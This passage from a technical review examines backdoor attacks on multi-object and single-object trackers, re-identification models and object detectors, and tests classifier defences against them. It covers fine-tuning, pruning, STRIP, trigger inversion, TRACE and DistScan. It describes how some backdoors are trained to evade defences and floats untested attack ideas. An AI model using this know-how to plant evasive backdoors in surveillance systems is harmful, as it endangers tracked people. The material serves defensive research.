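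- The re-ID branch produces 512 numbers for every position in the frame. The tracker reads off the numbers at each detected centre and uses them as that person's embedding.

FairMOT reads the embedding at the detected centre, so a detection error can also produce the wrong embedding. If a backdoor moved the centre of Anna's box onto Ben, the tracker would read Ben's embedding even if the re-ID branch worked perfectly. A displaced box has a similar effect in a pipeline with separate detection and re-ID networks, because the crop shows the wrong person. But a trigger that disturbed FairMOT's shared features could damage both outputs directly, much as FSBA disturbs every branch of a Siamese tracker through its backbone.

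A poisoned dataset could also affect both branches. The training annotations contain a box and an identity number for each person, so an attacker could delete the boxes of people with the trigger, swap their identities, or do both. A combined backdoor would be harder for the tracker to correct. If the trigger hid Anna from the detector for ten frames and then gave her a false embedding when she reappeared, the tracker would have neither a recent position nor a matching appearance to link her to her old track.

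Some newer trackers have no separate matching step. They represent each tracked person by a list of numbers called a query, which the network updates in every frame and passes to the next. In *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked five of these trackers at test time. In one example, they altered only frame 10 of a video. The tracker, MeMOTR, lost everyone in frame 11 and started new tracks only in frame 25, although all the frames in between were clean.

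Bouzidi and colleagues argue that this memory can smooth out an isolated error but can also carry a corrupted state forward, whereas conventional trackers limit the damage by matching each frame afresh. Conventional trackers do keep some state, however, and tracker hijacking exploits this by leaving a false velocity in the Kalman filter. That velocity affects one track, while the altered frame made MeMOTR lose track of everyone at once. A backdoor in such a network might need only one triggered frame, but an attacker would have to train the network to corrupt its memory as well as the current boxes.

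### Backdoors in complete trackers

Zhang and Lang use a poison-only attack to make a tracker lose any object that carries the trigger. The attacker adds a different faint pattern to each poisoned object, designing the pattern from features that a network extracts from the frame at several scales. The attacker chooses which frames to poison by analyzing motion between frames. Zhang and Lang report that poisoning a small part of the dataset significantly degrades both conventional trackers and joint models.

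This shows that a backdoor can get past the tracker's error correction. The result also fits the calculation above, since an object has to stay hidden in nearly every frame, or in long runs of frames, before its track disappears. However, a faint pattern added to the pixels is difficult to use in front of a real camera. *Towards Robust Dual-Trigger Physical Backdoor Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking* addresses physical triggers, which it describes as little studied for these trackers, and proposes two triggers instead of one to give the attacker more options.

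The test-time attacks allow finer control than either of these approaches. In tracker hijacking, the attacker uses the tracker's current prediction to decide where to place the false box. Tracklet-Switch adjusts its noise up to 60 times per frame and stops as soon as the tracker makes a mistake. A backdoor has no such feedback, because training fixes its response in advance.

That matters most for displaced boxes. Suppose a backdoor always moved a person's box 16 pixels to the left. The first few frames would disturb the velocity, as in the worked example, but the filter would soon follow the displaced box at the person's speed. When the trigger disappeared, the true box would overlap the prediction by 0.43, and the tracker would match them. The displacement has to keep growing to break the track reliably. An attacker might do this by training the detector to centre the box on the trigger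 and then moving the trigger away from the body, but nobody has tested this on a multi-object tracker.

Backdoors are better than adversarial patches at hiding people, because the attacker can train the model to respond to a trigger at many distances and angles. PapMOT's patches stopped working at about four metres, while the CIS-BA backdoor still hid a person at up to 17 metres.

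## How defences built for image classifiers perform on trackers and video models

Researchers designed most backdoor defences for image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of classes and process each picture independently. A tracker has no such list, so defences that examine the classes one by one can't run on it. Defences that alter the input or retrain the network can run on trackers, but they left much of the backdoor in place in tests against the FSBA and BadTrack attacks. Two classifier defences worked against the basic version of a third attack, TAT, but not against a version trained to resist them.

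Nearly all of these results come from the people who designed the attacks, and most cover one model and one dataset.

| Attack | Model | Test data | Defences tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSBA | SiamFC++ | OTB100 | Colour changes, noise, fine-tuning, pruning, mode connectivity repair |
| BadTrack, clean-label | SiamRPN++ (OSTrack for pruning) | VOT2018 (LaSOT for pruning) | Colour changes, noise, fine-tuning, pruning |
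| TAT | Two trackers | OTB100 | Fine-Pruning, STRIP |
| Action recognition trigger spread over time | SlowFast | UCF-101 | Nine methods, including STRIP and trigger reconstruction |
| DT-IBA (person re-ID) | Re-ID network | Market-1501, DukeMTMC-reID | Input filter, Fine-Pruning, Februus |
| CIS-BA (umbrella) | Object detectors | 30 triggered samples in the main test | Detector Cleanse, saliency maps |

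People who design an attack have little reason to adjust a defence until it works, so their reports that a defence failed are weaker evidence than their reports that one worked.

### Altering the input

A trigger often stops working if it looks different from the one the model learned, so a defender can alter every picture before the model processes it. With a classifier, the defender can flip, shrink or shift the picture, because a photograph of a cat still shows a cat afterwards. A tracker has to report the object's position, so Li and colleagues ruled out changes that move the object, leaving colour changes and noise.

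With FSBA's trigger in the first frame, SiamFC++'s precision was 25.5% without a defence, compared with 84.0% on clean videos. Random changes to hue, saturation, brightness or contrast, at strengths of up to 0.4, left precision below 40%. Adding noise left it below 30% and worsened tracking on clean videos.

Two of the four colour changes, hue and saturation, could not have worked because FSBA's trigger is a black-and-white square, and they leave black, white and grey unchanged. Changes in brightness and contrast do affect the square, but it remains a pattern of light and dark.

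Huang and colleagues ran similar tests on SiamRPN++ with BadTrack's clean-label backdoor. Noise and stronger changes to hue or saturation lowered the tracker's scores on both clean and triggered videos. Changes to brightness and contrast didn't restore tracking either.

Some geometric changes may be practical defences for trackers. A defender could mirror every frame, run the tracker and mirror its boxes back to get the correct positions. Mirroring would change the trigger only if it were asymmetrical. Shifting the whole frame would not help, because the tracker crops around the object and the trigger would move with the object.

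### Retraining on clean data

Fine-tuning as a defence means training a finished network a little further on clean data. It relies on the tendency of networks to forget behaviour that training no longer reinforces. This tendency does not depend on classes, so the method applies to trackers without changes.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored SiamFC++ for 20 epochs, as many as in its original training, on 5% or 10% of the clean samples from either the tracker's own training sets or GOT-10k. Fine-tuning helped more than colour changes or noise, but in every case precision was still more than 40 points higher on clean videos than on triggered ones.

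One likely reason is that clean videos contain no triggers, so fine-tuning on them never penalises the tracker's response to one. It only rewards the tracker for following ordinary objects, which it already does well.

Fine-tuning reversed roughly two-fifths of the performance loss that BadTrack caused in SiamRPN++. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored tracker on 5% of the clean training data for 20 epochs. Its expected average overlap on triggered VOT2018 videos rose from 0.075 to about 0.2, compared with 0.368 on clean videos before fine-tuning.

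Fine-tuning on all the clean training data did not fully restore tracking on triggered videos, and overfitting lowered the score on clean videos. Fine-tuning on this much data takes as much work as training a new tracker, so anyone who has the data would do better to train one from scratch.

### Mode connectivity repair

Mode connectivity repair needs two trained copies of the same network. Copies that start from different random weights usually end up with very different ones, and simply averaging them tends to work badly. However, there is often a curved path between the two sets of weights along which every network performs well on clean data. The defender uses clean samples to find such a path and takes the network at its midpoint, hoping it lacks the backdoor.

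Li and colleagues trained a second backdoored SiamFC++ for this test and spent 100 epochs fitting each path.

| Clean samples used | Precision, no trigger (%) | Precision, trigger in first frame (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 84.0 | 25.5 |
| 5% | 82.0 | 17.3 |
| 10% | 84.1 | 22.1 |

The repaired trackers lost triggered objects slightly more often than the original did. Li and colleagues suspect that repairing each frame isn't enough because tracking is much more complex than classification. That explanation doesn't fit this test well, because only the first frame had a trigger. A buyer would also rarely have two separately trained copies of the same tracker.

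### Removing quiet channels

Pruning assumes that a backdoor depends on parts of the network that stay inactive on clean inputs. The defender runs clean samples through the network, finds the channels with the weakest responses and removes them. Fine-Pruning also fine-tunes the remaining network.

Li and colleagues pruned the last layers of SiamFC++'s backbone:

| Channels removed | Precision, no trigger (%) | Precision, trigger in first frame (%) |
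|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.0 | 25.5 |
| 5% | 51.0 | 26.7 |
| 10% | 51.0 | 27.4 |
| 20% | 50.4 | 29.0 |
| 30% | 43.3 | 21.7 |

Removing the least active 5% of channels lowered the tracker's precision on clean videos by 33 points and had almost no effect on the backdoor. Removing 20% lowered precision by less than one additional point. The least active channels clearly mattered for ordinary tracking. Li and colleagues describe only the pruning step, and fine-tuning afterwards might have restored some of the lost precision.

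OSTrack is a transformer, so Huang and colleagues removed its least important attention heads, the units that relate image patches to one another. As they removed more heads, scores on triggered LaSOT videos rose slightly but never returned to normal, while scores on clean videos fell.

Fine-Pruning did much better against the basic version of TAT. As more channels were pruned, the tracker's box landed on the trigger far less often. But a version of TAT trained to resist pruning still had 89% precision on the trigger with half of the channels removed.

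The attacks' goals may explain why pruning worked on basic TAT but not on FSBA. TAT trains a tracker to recognise a particular pattern, and this recognition could depend on a small group of channels. FSBA rewards any change in the features, so its effect may be spread across channels that the tracker also needs for ordinary objects.

The DT-IBA paper reports pruning selected layers of a person re-identification model until only 5% of their neurons remained. The attack's success rate and the model's accuracy on clean images fell at about the same pace, so pruning never removed the backdoor while leaving the model useful.

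### Blending in other pictures

STRIP examines inputs while the model is in use. It blends each input with several unrelated pictures, one at a time, and checks whether the prediction changes. A clean photograph of a cat might get a different label with each blend, but an image with a strong trigger keeps getting the attacker's label.

STRIP measures the uncertainty of the predictions by their entropy,

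$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to class $i$. If the probabilities for a blended clean picture are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the entropy is 1.57. If a trigger holds them at 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it is 0.16. STRIP flags inputs with unusually low entropy.

STRIP measures the entropy of a classifier's class probabilities. Trackers don't output these, so the TAT paper blended an unrelated background into the search region and measured the entropy of the tracker's score map instead. With basic TAT, the map's peak stayed on the trigger after blending, which made the attack detectable. A tracker backdoored with a version of TAT trained to resist STRIP had about the same range of entropy as a normal tracker.

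Training a backdoored tracker to resist both Fine-Pruning and STRIP only slightly reduced the attack's success and the tracker's accuracy on clean videos. On OTB100, a SiamRPN++ trained this way still put its box on the trigger in 92.4% of frames, compared with 97.8% for the basic attack. Its AUC on clean videos was 63.8 instead of 64.6. Relying on either defence therefore means assuming that the attacker hasn't trained the model to resist it.

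The adapted STRIP test suits TAT because TAT's trigger always attracts the box. FSBA and BadTrack make the box leave the object without determining where it goes, so their triggers may not produce a stable peak for the test to detect.

### Searching for the trigger

Some defences try to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model. Neural Cleanse, the best-known of them, searches separately for each class $c$. It looks for a pattern $t$ and a mask $m$ that turn every clean picture $x$ into that class, while keeping the mask as small as possible:

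$$\min_{m,t}\;\sum_x \mathcal{L}\big(f((1-m)\otimes x+m\otimes t),\,c\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the classification error, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to keeping the mask small. A backdoored class should need a much smaller mask than the others, because a small trigger for it already exists.

Suppose the smallest masks for five classes cover 90, 95, 100, 105 and 20 pixels. The median is 95. The distances from the median are 5, 0, 5, 10 and 75, and the median of those distances is 5. Dividing each distance by 5 gives the last class an anomaly index of 15. The usual threshold is 2, and no other class exceeds it, so the defender concludes that the last class is the attacker's target.

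Trigger inversion searches for the smallest patch that makes a classifier assign images to each class, then flags any class whose patch is unusually small compared with the others. A tracker only separates one object from its background, so it has no such classes to search over. A defender could still search for a patch that makes the tracker lose its target. But adversarial patches can do this to trackers without a backdoor too, and the defender would have no patches for other classes to compare it with to judge whether it was suspiciously small.

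Other models without classes raise the same problem. *SecureGaze* (2025) presents what it describes as the first backdoor defence for gaze estimation, where a network predicts which direction a person is looking. The defence inspects the model rather than the data. Such defences may be a better starting point for trackers than methods that compare classes, although a gaze model, unlike a tracker, has no template and doesn't feed its output back into its next input.

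Action recognisers do have classes, so defences built for image classifiers run on them in much the same way. One study introduced a trigger built from faint waves in time and space, then tested several of these defences on SlowFast against that trigger and five ordinary image triggers. The researchers set STRIP to raise a false alarm on 15% of clean clips. PT-RED and TABOR, like Neural Cleanse, reconstruct triggers.

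| Trigger | Triggered clips that STRIP caught (%) | Neural Cleanse index | PT-RED index | TABOR index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over time | 25.7 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| BadNet | 93.5 | 134.1 | 13.5 | 7.2 |
| Blend | 96.8 | 173.1 | 9.6 | 18.7 |
| SIG | 98.8 | 269.2 | 2.3 | 15.5 |
| WaNet | 24.5 | 166.7 | 23.5 | 120.6 |
| FTrojan | 24.9 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

All three reconstruction methods missed the trigger spread over time. They found the ordinary triggers in 14 of 15 cases, the exception being TABOR, which narrowly missed FTrojan. The test made the task easier by limiting the search to ten of the 101 classes, including the target.

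STRIP's poor result has less to do with the temporal dimension of video, since it did equally badly against WaNet and FTrojan, which alter each frame separately but faintly. STRIP blends in another clip, which probably masks any faint trigger.

### Removing backdoors from action recognisers

The same researchers also tried to repair the backdoored SlowFast. The table gives the share of triggered clips that still received the attacker's label.

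| Trigger | No defence (%) | Fine-Pruning (%) | Distillation (%) | Unlearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over time | 97.9 | 86.8 | 86.1 | 97.9 |
| BadNet | 98.6 | 61.7 | 98.3 | 49.3 |
| Blend | 99.4 | 92.9 | 99.9 | 84.9 |
| SIG | 99.9 | 96.8 | 99.9 | 22.9 |
| WaNet | 95.3 | 89.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| FTrojan | 83.4 | 8.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

In distillation, the backdoored network learns to imitate another network on clean clips. In unlearning, the defender pastes a reconstructed trigger onto clean clips and trains the network to label them correctly. Unlearning depends on the quality of the reconstruction, which is why it had no effect on the trigger that was spread over time.

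No method worked on every trigger, though unlearning came closest. Blend's static image survived all three repairs almost as well as the trigger spread over time, so an attacker doesn't need a complicated temporal pattern to build a backdoor that survives these methods.

The researchers also tested two defences that apply before or during training. Activation clustering, which looks for a separate group of samples within a class, detected none of the clips poisoned with the distributed trigger and wrongly flagged 9% of the clean ones. The other defence splits training into stages so that the network learns general features before it sees any labels. It barely affected the distributed backdoor and cut accuracy on clean clips from 81.0% to 41.9%. However, the researchers had simplified this defence to save computing time, so the full method might do better.

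### Cleaning the training data

Defences that examine the training data can help only against poison-only attacks such as BadTrack. Huang and colleagues suggest mixing or regenerating the backgrounds of training videos, which could destroy BadTrack's trigger because the trigger always sits beside the object. They warn that the new backgrounds must still make sense, since a tracker learns from them what to ignore. They don't report testing this defence.

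Huang and colleagues recommend downloading datasets from official sources and checking that a newly trained tracker matches published results. The second check would be more likely to catch FSBA on SiamRPN++ than BadTrack, which barely affects tracking on clean videos. They also expect trackers that keep learning during the video to be harder to attack, as DiMP was.

### Defences against re-identification backdoors

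Neural Cleanse's search makes little sense for DT-IBA, which hides a different code in the image for each target, including people who weren't in the training set. DT-IBA was tested against pruning and two other defences.

One defence was a filter network that sorts pictures into clean and poisoned. It recognised more than 99% of clean pictures but let through 98.7% of the poisoned ones on Market-1501 and 97.3% on DukeMTMC-reID.

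Februus finds the area that most influences the model's output, cuts it out and paints in a replacement. It assumes that a trigger occupies one small area and attracts most of the model's attention. DT-IBA's trigger is a code that covers the whole picture, and the model's attention stays on the person's body and clothes. After Februus had repainted the pictures, the attack still succeeded 93.75% of the time. A purple shoulder bag used as a trigger fits the assumption better because it sits in one place, though it may be harder to paint out of a small surveillance crop.

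### Defences for object detectors

Detector Cleanse adapts STRIP to object detectors by pasting pieces of other objects into each detected box. Unusually low entropy in the resulting predictions suggests a backdoor that changes labels, while unusually high entropy suggests one that hides objects.

Zhao and colleagues tested the defence on 30 samples with CIS-BA's umbrella trigger. It flagged five (16.7%) when the backdoor changed the person's label and one (3.3%) when the backdoor hid the person. They believe the pieces that the defence pastes into each image break the arrangement of person and umbrella, which switches off the backdoor and leaves nothing unusual to detect.

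If so, the pasting itself might work as a defence, since the detector would find the person again. Zhao and colleagues report how many samples the method flagged, but not how often the pasting restored the correct output.

They also made saliency maps, which show the parts of a picture that most affect the output, and found no suspicious hot spot for either kind of attack. They give no test results for DJANGO, a method that reconstructs triggers for detectors, but argue that it must fail because it looks for a small, fixed pattern, whereas their trigger is a spatial relation.

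Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, point out that Detector Cleanse requires the defender to know details of the attack in advance. Their own method, TRACE, doesn't, and it needs only the detector's output. It makes two kinds of altered copies of each picture:

- It faintly blends in different backgrounds. The detector's confidence in an ordinary object changes with the scene, but its confidence in a trigger that imitates an object hardly changes.
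- It adds pieces of other objects. Here the detections in a triggered picture vary more than those in a clean one, which helps to expose triggers that make objects disappear.

In one example, Zhang and colleagues blended 50 backgrounds into a picture with a trigger that the detector mistook for a person, and the variance of the confidence score was only 0.008. Objects with a standard appearance, such as stop signs, also get very steady scores, so TRACE compares suspicious objects with reference pictures and ignores those that look genuine.

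Across seven attacks and three datasets, TRACE improved on earlier defences by 30% in AUROC, a measure of how well a test separates triggered pictures from clean ones. However, it requires a lot of computation on video, because testing 50 altered copies of each frame at 30 frames per second would take 1,500 detector runs every second. A defender could check only some frames, but might miss a brief trigger.

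### Scanning a detector before use

*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes DistScan, a scanner that counts the classes of the candidate boxes before the detector discards overlapping ones. In a normal detector, these classes occur about as often as they did in the training data. A backdoor can disturb these proportions even on clean pictures, so DistScan doesn't need a trigger or have to search for one.

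DistScan compares the candidates' class proportions $P$ with the training proportions $Q$ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_c P_c\ln\frac{P_c}{M_c}+\tfrac12\sum_c Q_c\ln\frac{Q_c}{M_c},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

Suppose the training data contained 50% people, 30% cars and 20% dogs. If the candidates have the same proportions, the divergence is 0. If they are 30% people, 30% cars and 40% dogs, it is about 0.03. DistScan flags the model if the divergence exceeds a threshold.

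DistScan averaged 97.0% accuracy on 288 YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN models, 27 percentage points higher than the best earlier method that could run on them. That figure is somewhat inflated because Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the models they were testing, although they did the same for the other methods.

The attacks tested were also severe. A single trigger disrupted the detection of every object in the scene, and Wang and colleagues kept only backdoored models whose detection almost completely failed when the trigger appeared. A backdoor that hides only the person wearing a particular T-shirt might shift the proportions much less.

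DistScan would be no use on a detector that finds only pedestrians, as many detectors in multi-object trackers do. With only one class, that class's proportion is always 100%, so the divergence is always 0. DistScan couldn't run on a single-object tracker.

In January 2026, *BadDet+* counted only one method designed specifically to remove backdoors from detectors. The paper did not test adversarial fine-tuning because the classifier version can't be applied directly to detectors. That version alters images until the network mislabels them, then trains it to label them correctly.

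By May, *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) had adapted the approach to object detectors. In a detector, the other predictions in the image dilute the training signal from one attacked object, so the method adds a loss for that object alone. This loss raises the score of the object's true class and lowers the scores of competing classes.

### Checking consistency across frames

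The 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* devotes its section on task-specific defences to classification and object detection. Even the detector defences above examine one image at a time, so they don't use the extra information in a video.

TRACE changes the background artificially, but in video the background behind a walking person changes naturally. A defender could follow the detector's confidence in that person from frame to frame and look for unusually steady scores. This would take almost no extra computation, because the detector already processes those frames. However, a printed trigger's effect can flicker as its wearer moves, so the scores might not be steady.

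A defender could check a single-object tracker by running it backwards through the video, from its last predicted box to the first frame, where its box should match the one the user drew. If FSBA's first-frame trigger had made the tracker switch to a passer-by, the backward run would start with a clean template of the passer-by and would probably end on that person instead of the original object. The mismatch would show that the tracker had lost its object, but ordinary tracking errors would produce the same kind of mismatch. The check would also come too late for a car or drone that has to react immediately.
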